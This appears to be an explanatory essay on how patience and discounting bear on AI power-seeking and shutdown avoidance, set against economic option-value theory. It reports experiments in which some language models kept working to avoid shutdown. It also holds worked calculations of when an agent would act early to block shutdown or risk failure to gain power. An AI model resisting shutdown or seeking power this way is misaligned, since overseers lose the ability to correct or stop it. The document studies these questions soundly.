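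Thorstad also examines a 2023 model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar in which patience matters directly. A trained agent meets a new situation where it can shut down or move to other states, including one it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutdown and γ is high enough, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the recurring state produces a function that does not. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data, so the chance of getting one that favours shutdown is at most half. Thorstad rejects this assumption because someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one and their past experience fits either choice.

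### Agents that do not compare short and long lives

Thornley proposes giving up completeness and training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent could still prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today if it would run for both days either way. But it would have no preference between a life that ends today and one that ends tomorrow, so the chain of comparisons in his third theorem would never start. An agent that found those two lives equally good would prefer either one if that life included one more fact, whereas this agent would still have no preference. In principle, it could be very patient within a life of a given length without giving anything up to make that life longer.

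Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) tried to train such agents in small grid worlds. The agent collects coins and can step on a button that postpones shutdown. The training rewards it for choosing each available length of life equally often and for collecting as many coins as it can within the length it chooses. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

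Thorstad objects that agents trained in this way perform badly whenever a longer life would be more productive. If a short life yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, an ordinary agent will choose the long life, but an agent trained in this way will average 50.5 coins. The loss has no upper limit, because the long life could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the total number of coins. A defender could add that the loss arises only where the agent decides how long it runs, and that a developer who wants the other coins can leave it on. That answer is less convincing for an agent that has to look after itself to work, such as a robot that must recharge its own battery.

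### Experiments with language models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing systems resist shutdown. As Thorstad reports, they asked thirteen language models to solve maths problems, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, the models learned that using the command again would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5 but was still 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

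Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* follows up on earlier results from Palisade Research. The DeepMind researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition and counted anything other than immediately running the command as a failure to comply.

| Condition | Compliance, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that it must comply | 84% |
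| Clear statement that shutdown comes first | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown request after it has finished the task | 100% |

The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. Gemini's reasoning showed it trying to finish the maths task or save its answers, and sometimes suspecting a trick. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive, although they did not rule out a mild preference for staying on. A commenter replied that instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will avoid shutdown to finish a task, and that an explicit instruction only overrides that tendency. Both readings fit the data, because Gemini's reasoning cited the unfinished task and it complied more as the instructions became clearer. The researchers did not test whether a clear instruction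 would still work if the task mattered more.

Neither experiment directly tested patience, because neither varied how far off the benefits of staying on were or required the models to give up success now to avoid a shutdown later. The condition in which the task was already finished comes closest. In terms of Thornley's example, each later step was then worth nothing to the model, so even a very patient agent would give up nothing to reach them. But an impatient agent would also have complied.

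To test patience, researchers could let a model skip some of its current problems to prevent a shutdown several problems later, and vary the delay and the number of problems at stake. The most problems it was willing to skip could be used to estimate something like a discount factor. *ShutdownMod* (2026) is a possible starting point, because it inserts shutdown requests into recorded runs of AI agents on other tasks and gives the agent a way to check that each request is genuine. Running it on short and long tasks would show whether agents resist more when they have more work left, but the test would also have to make agents give something up to resist in order to separate patience from devotion to the task.

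## Where the economic models and the AI theorems agree and where they part

A firm that waits for news about widget prices and an agent that heads for the room with two corners gain from the same piece of arithmetic. If X and Y are uncertain payoffs, then

average of max(X, Y) ≥ max(average of X, average of Y)

The left side is the expected payoff of choosing after seeing the payoffs, and the right side is the expected payoff of choosing beforehand. At a discount rate of 10%, building the widget factory next year will bring either a gain of 1,700 or a loss of 500. A firm that has already promised to build expects the average, 600, while a firm that can still decline expects 850. In the eight-state world of Turner and colleagues, one corner with a reward between 0 and 1 is worth 1/2 per step on average, and the better of two corners is worth 2/3. Choosing late adds nothing if the same option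 always turns out best, as with the factory at 5%, which covered its cost even after bad news.

The inequality contains no discount rate. Patience matters because of the circumstances of the choice, such as what is lost by postponing it and how long the payoff lasts. Economists and AI researchers make different assumptions about these circumstances. There seems to be no published comparison of the two sets of assumptions like the one below. The closest is a remark by Turner and colleagues that their work is related to turnpike theory, the branch of economics that studies why certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal.

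### The assumptions side by side

| | Economic models | AI theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Who is uncertain | The investor, job seeker or planner, about future payoffs | An outside observer, about the agent's rewards |
| What the chooser learns before choosing | Prices, demand, wage offers, the worth of a valley | Nothing, because the agent knows its rewards from the start |
| Cost of keeping options open | Lost sales, a period's wage, a decade of electricity | No separate cost, only poor rewards in the states on the way |
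| What stays the same when the discount rate changes | Yearly income, growth or the payout rate, depending on the model | The map of states and the reward in each |
| What the result measures | A sum of money, or a trigger | An average reward per step (POWER), or a count of reward functions |
| What the discount rate is | Usually a market price for time and risk | Part of the agent's objective |
| Other decision-makers | Rivals, in some models | None |

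The right-hand column describes the theorems of Turner and colleagues. Other AI work combines features of both columns. In the off-switch game, the robot is uncertain and learns from a person's decision, much as an investor learns from the market. Thornley's agent has to give something up to tamper with its shutdown button.

### An agent that knows its rewards and one that learns them

A constructed example shows how much the top two rows matter. An agent can settle immediately in one state and collect that state's reward at every step, or spend one step without any reward and then settle in the best of n other states. Each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others.

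Suppose first that the agent knows all its rewards, as in the theorems. Let a be the reward in the state it can have now and m the highest of the n later ones. Settling now is worth a/(1 − γ) and waiting is worth γm/(1 − γ), so the agent waits if γm is more than a. Because a is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the chance that it is below γm is γm itself. The average of m is n/(n + 1). An observer who knows nothing about the agent's rewards should therefore expect it to wait with probability

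γn/(n + 1)

Now suppose the agent at first knows only what the observer knows, and discovers the n rewards during the empty step. Settling now is worth 1/2 per step on average, and waiting is worth γn/(n + 1), so this agent waits if γ is above (n + 1)/(2n).

| Later states (n) | Informed agents that wait, γ = 0.9 | Informed agents that wait, γ = 0.99 | Discount factor above which a learning agent waits | Learning agent's waiting premium, γ = 0.9 | Learning agent's waiting premium, γ = 0.99 |
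|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 66% | 0.75 | 1.0 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 68% | 74% | 0.67 | 1.8 | 24.3 |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 0.55 | 3.2 | 40.0 |

A learning agent waits exactly when more than half of the informed agents would. But with three later states, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the share of informed agents that wait by about seven percentage points, while it multiplies the learning agent's premium by fourteen.

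The two agents also have different reasons to wait. Removing every later state except the informed agent's favourite would not affect that agent, since it was never going to use the others. The same change would remove the learning agent's whole reason to wait, because a single later state is worth γ/2 per step and settling now is worth 1/2. So the informed agent places no value on flexibility, while the economist's investor does. The informed agent wants one particular state, and an observer who doesn't know which one will usually find it where there are more states.

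The match between the two agents depends on rewards being uniformly distributed. More than half of informed agents wait if the median of γm − a is positive, while the learning agent waits if the mean of γm − a is positive. These conditions are equivalent for uniform rewards but not in general.

Suppose that each state has a 10% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise gives 0.1, and that there are three later states. The learning agent waits at any discount factor above 0.55, but only 24% of informed agents ever do, even at 0.99. At 0.9, about two thirds of informed agents would lose only 0.01 per step by waiting, while the 24% gain 0.8 each. The reverse can also happen. If each reward is equally likely to be 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and there are two later states, 53% of informed agents wait at any discount factor between 0.1 and 1, but the learning agent waits only above 0.59. The results differ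 because an average reflects how much each agent gains or loses by waiting, while a count does not. Knowing that most goals favour keeping options open therefore tells us little about how much an agent gains by doing so, and a high option value does not mean that most goals favour waiting.

### Why patience has a clearer direction in the theorems

Lowering the discount rate had no single effect in the economic models. The factory's waiting premium rose and then fell as the rate dropped, and the hurdle for an investment moved either way depending on what stayed fixed. In the eight-state world, by contrast, the average value of the right room grows steadily relative to shutdown as patience increases.

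One reason is that every quantity in that world is a reward per step, so a higher discount factor increases the weight on future rewards in every branch. Unlike the basic job search, the factory also has a one-off cost, and a low discount rate makes that cost easy to recover even after bad news.

The reversal also appears in the agent's world when there is a one-off cost. Suppose a state will give either 0.1 or 0.5 per step, with equal probability, and entering it costs 2. The agent can enter now, enter one step later when it knows the reward, or stay out and get nothing. The premium for waiting is 0.20 at a discount factor of 0.8, 0.35 at 0.9, and zero at 0.95, where the agent should enter at once. The theorems still hold here, but their results come from counting over every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. Those shuffles put the cost in many different places, whereas an investor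 knows where it is.

The other reason is that a market interest rate rarely falls alone, because expected growth may fall with it, whereas an agent's discount factor is a property of the agent that a researcher can change in the model without changing anything else. The question of what to hold fixed, on which Pindyck differed from McDonald and Siegel, therefore does not come up.

Irreversibility, though, plays much the same role in the economic models and the AI theorems. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can go from either of two states to the other in one step, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.1 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. An agent in the wrong state can step across, losing at most about one step's reward, and that loss matters less the longer the future it cares about. For a patient agent,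 then, only moves it cannot undo make much difference to its POWER. Pindyck made a similar point about investment, that a firm has no reason to delay building a factory it could resell for the full price.

### What remains without discounting

If the theorems depended on patience, they would fail for agents with no discount rate. Two philosophers have studied such agents. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who cares only about how the world turns out. An observer treats her desires as a random draw. Before learning anything about them, the observer has the same expectation of how much she likes each possible world, and considers a liking above that average as probable as one equally far below it. The observer also learns nothing about her liking for one world from her liking for another.

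Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two one-off acts, however complicated their consequences. With three or more acts, a small bias appears. If how much she likes each world also follows a bell curve, with the same spread for every world, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of a sure outcome is how much she likes it. The value of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of how much she likes each, which varies only about 0.71 times as much. An act whose value varies more is more likely to be her best option, and also more likely to be her worst. The observer's uncertainty about her preferences works like volatility in a share price, which makes the price more likely to end far above a set level. In Gallow's illustration, the chances that each of three such acts is best are 38%, 33% and 29%.

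The stronger bias appears in a game Gallow calls "Take or Wait?". Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. On the first day she compares one prize with the best of all the rest, so she will probably wait. If there are ten prizes and how much she likes each one is drawn independently from the same distribution, she takes the first with probability 1/10. This is the constructed example with γ set to 1, where informed agents wait with probability n/(n + 1).

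Impatience weakens the bias towards waiting. With three prizes, uniformly distributed likings and a discount for each day of delay, Sia waits on the first day in 27% of cases at a discount factor of 0.5, 57% at 0.9 and 66% at 0.99, compared with 67% without discounting. She tends to wait because there are more choices later, and a high discount factor only keeps the delay from cancelling that effect.

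Gallow warns against reading the bias as an instinct for survival. In his example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. She is more likely to play than not, because playing leads to more choices. In a simplified version, surviving one shot lets her choose between two new outcomes, and the value she places on each outcome, including death, is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. She then plays in 64% of cases. If death is always worth 0 to her, she still plays in 56%.

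He also points out that something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not likely to try to become one, because he cares more about the time it would take. Thorstad similarly distinguishes what would help an agent reach its goals from what the agent will pursue. Environmental economists make this distinction too, since preserving a valley can have a positive quasi-option value and still not be worth the delay. POWER is like quasi-option value in this respect, since it leaves out what the agent must give up to reach the more powerful state.

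Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that agents seek power. His agents move through a decision tree of choices and chance events, and care only about the final outcome. He describes each position in the tree by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about from there, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. One position gives the agent more power than another if its set contains everything in the other's set and something more. Tarsney proves that an agent with a random utility function is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might for an agent with more money or computing power, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would accept some loss or risk to get there.

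This definition brings the two literatures closer than POWER does, because it covers information. Free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. The planner who will hear from the biologists next decade can still decide in advance to dam the valley or to preserve it, and can also let the choice depend on the news. So Arrow and Fisher's gain from learning is one kind of power in Tarsney's sense. Survival is another, with a little idealisation, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually bring about the same lottery by doing nothing.

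### Positions that cannot be ranked

Tarsney's positive results cover only pairs of positions in which one set of lotteries contains the other, or a relabelled copy of it. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. He also proves that no measure can rank every pair of positions and still predict what most agents would choose, unless the observer knows something about the agent's goals.

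His proof uses a choice between two doors. Suppose, for example, that there are ten possible outcomes. Behind the veto door, the agent can rule out one outcome, and chance picks among the other nine with equal probability. Behind the boost door, the agent can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, and the others get 1/12 each.

| Agent's utilities | Veto door | Boost door |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
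| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Each outcome uniform from 0 to 1 (average) | 0.545 | 0.568 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. The last row is a new calculation. It shows that POWER avoids this problem because Turner and colleagues first choose a distribution of rewards, which lets them give every state a number. A different distribution could reverse the order. In the constructed example, changing from uniform rewards to rare large ones likewise made the count and the average give different orders.

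Investors don't have this difficulty, at least among themselves. They may disagree about future widget prices, but they all prefer more money to less, so they can rank any two projects once they agree on the probabilities. Option pricing is precise largely because everyone knows the agent's goal. The less an observer knows about the goal, the fewer comparisons they can settle mathematically.

Tarsney thinks his results predict more about agents with a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every such agent could do at least as well with absolute power as without it. If its best outcome is worth 1, its worst 0 and its present position 0.6, it should accept up to a 40% risk of the worst outcome for a chance at absolute power. An agent that can already expect 0.95 should accept only up to 5%. Tarsney expects the tendency to seek power to predict relatively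 little in a world of many powerful actors, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power and pursuing it is dangerous.

This calculation leaves out time, and including it shows the effect of patience. Suppose an agent seeking power gets nothing for 20 steps and then, if it succeeds, a reward of 1 at every step. If it stays where it is, it gets 0.6 at every step. At a discount factor of 0.99, it accepts a risk of failure of up to 27%. At 0.9, it would refuse even a sure success, because the reward comes too late. Tarsney's undiscounted agent accepts the most risk, so his 40% is the ceiling for this example.

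### Rivals

The factory was worth more if the firm waited, assuming the opportunity would still be there next year. Waiting is worth less if a rival might take the whole market first. At a discount rate of 10%, a 22% chance of losing the market is enough to make the firm build now. At 8%, a 3% chance is enough, because waiting was only slightly better than building even without a rival. This agrees with the evidence on property developers and with Chetty's model, in which competition also weakens the reason to wait.

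The theorems of Turner and colleagues include no rival agents. Anyone else in the agent's world is part of the fixed rules that determine the next state. The theorems therefore don't address whether an agent that gains power must take it from others, which is a central question about powerful AI systems.

Tarsney points out that power in his sense does not have to be scarce. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, but who would all go along with anyone who suggested something else. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and won't give way, one person can get what they want only if the others cannot prevent it, so seeking power means, at least in part, disempowering others. He leaves the question of exactly when this happens to later work.

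Rivalry also changes the effect of patience on timing. The agent in the earlier example can prevent a possible shutdown by giving up 3 units of reward, either now or at the next step, when it will know whether anyone means to press the button. The shutdown would come two steps from now, and each step after that is worth 1 if the agent is on. Now suppose its opponents may remove its ability to interfere by the next step. The agent should act now if the chance of this is above 61% at a discount factor of 0.9, or above about 3% at 0.99. Patience makes an agent more willing to wait for information while its options are safe, but more willing to act early when someone may take them away, because it has more to lose by being too late.

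### Do trained systems have a discount rate?

All these results take the discount factor as given, but a trained system may plan with a different factor from the one engineers set for its training. Researchers have tried to measure the time preferences of language models directly, usually by asking them to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later.

The most detailed figures come from *EconEvals* (2025), which tested sixteen models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model had to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger amount in a month, six months, a year or five years. The researchers asked each question twenty times, reversing the order of the options in half of the trials, and calculated the yearly interest rate that best fitted the answers. They also gave each model a reliability score for how closely its answers matched a single rate, where 1 means perfect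 consistency and 0.5 is what random choices would score.

| Model | Implied yearly rate | Yearly discount factor | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.90 | 0.80 |

These are the extremes and four models from between them. Fifteen of the sixteen models scored at least 0.80 for reliability, and newer models were generally more consistent. Adding a user's name to the question had no significant effect on the implied rate. Across 36 names and six models, the choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation in that rate.

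The rates look like a firm's cost of capital, which is a reason to doubt that they measure patience. An adviser who didn't discount the future would still tell a user to take $100 now instead of $103 in a year if a savings account paid 5%. The models may have learned what money usually earns. When the prompt in a further test stated the user's interest rate, all fifteen models tested chose in line with it at least 94% of the time. Because one sentence in the prompt can replace the models' rates, they are closer to the market rate economists use than to the γ in an agent's objective.

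If a model did discount its own future at such a rate, it would be extremely patient by the theorems' standards. Even at 11.4% a year, a payoff loses only about 0.03% of its value for each day of delay. At that rate, Thornley's fact-finding agent would give up more than 99.9 facts today to find 100 tomorrow.

Other studies disagree about whether the choices fit a discount rate. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers had models choose between smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones. A model that discounts normally should choose the later sum more often as the extra money grows relative to the delay. Most models did not, including several that reason at length before answering. The two studies used different amounts, wording and ways of fitting the data, any of which might explain the difference in results. It would be unwise to rely on a measured rate that appears under only one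 set of questions.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's choices closely fit a hyperbolic curve, and that this kind of curve fits larger models better than smaller ones. The main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so the result describes only consistent models. Under ordinary discounting at 10% a year, a payoff thirty years away has a weight of 0.06. Under a hyperbolic curve that also starts at 10%, with weight 1/(1 + 0.1t) after t years, it has a weight of 0.25, and the rate between one year and the next falls to 2.5% by then. An agent with hyperbolic discounting would abandon its patient plans as their time came closer, like the job seekers who keep putting off their search. Turner and colleagues' theorems assume a constant γ, so they do not apply directly to such an agent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language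 Model* (2026) leaves the shape of the curve open and suggests that the functions economists use for people may not be the ones that best describe AI systems.

A model's choice may not express a preference of its own. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and slightly less money sooner. When asked how it knew what to choose, the model replied that it had no personal preferences or use for money, and that it had estimated a discount rate typical of people in such experiments. Models' explanations of their answers are not always accurate, but if this one is, the test measured what the model had learned about human impatience.

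Behaviour on longer tasks may be a better guide, because the model then faces the consequences of its earlier choices. *EconEvals* includes a task in which a model has up to 100 attempts to find the best way to spend a budget. After each attempt it learns how good the plan was, and only the best plan counts towards its score. Trying a bad new plan therefore does not lower the score, while repeating an old one gives up a chance to learn. In the harder versions, the older reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini repeated themselves more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did, although all of them had instructions to explore thoroughly.

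A patient doctor in the Gittins problem also explores more than an impatient one, so the newer models behave more like agents that value their later attempts. The link to patience is loose, however. Models that explored more did not clearly score higher, and a model may repeat a plan because it can't think of a better one. The researchers could separate impatience from a lack of ideas by penalizing each poor plan and varying the number of attempts left. A model that takes later attempts into account should explore more when it has more of them left.
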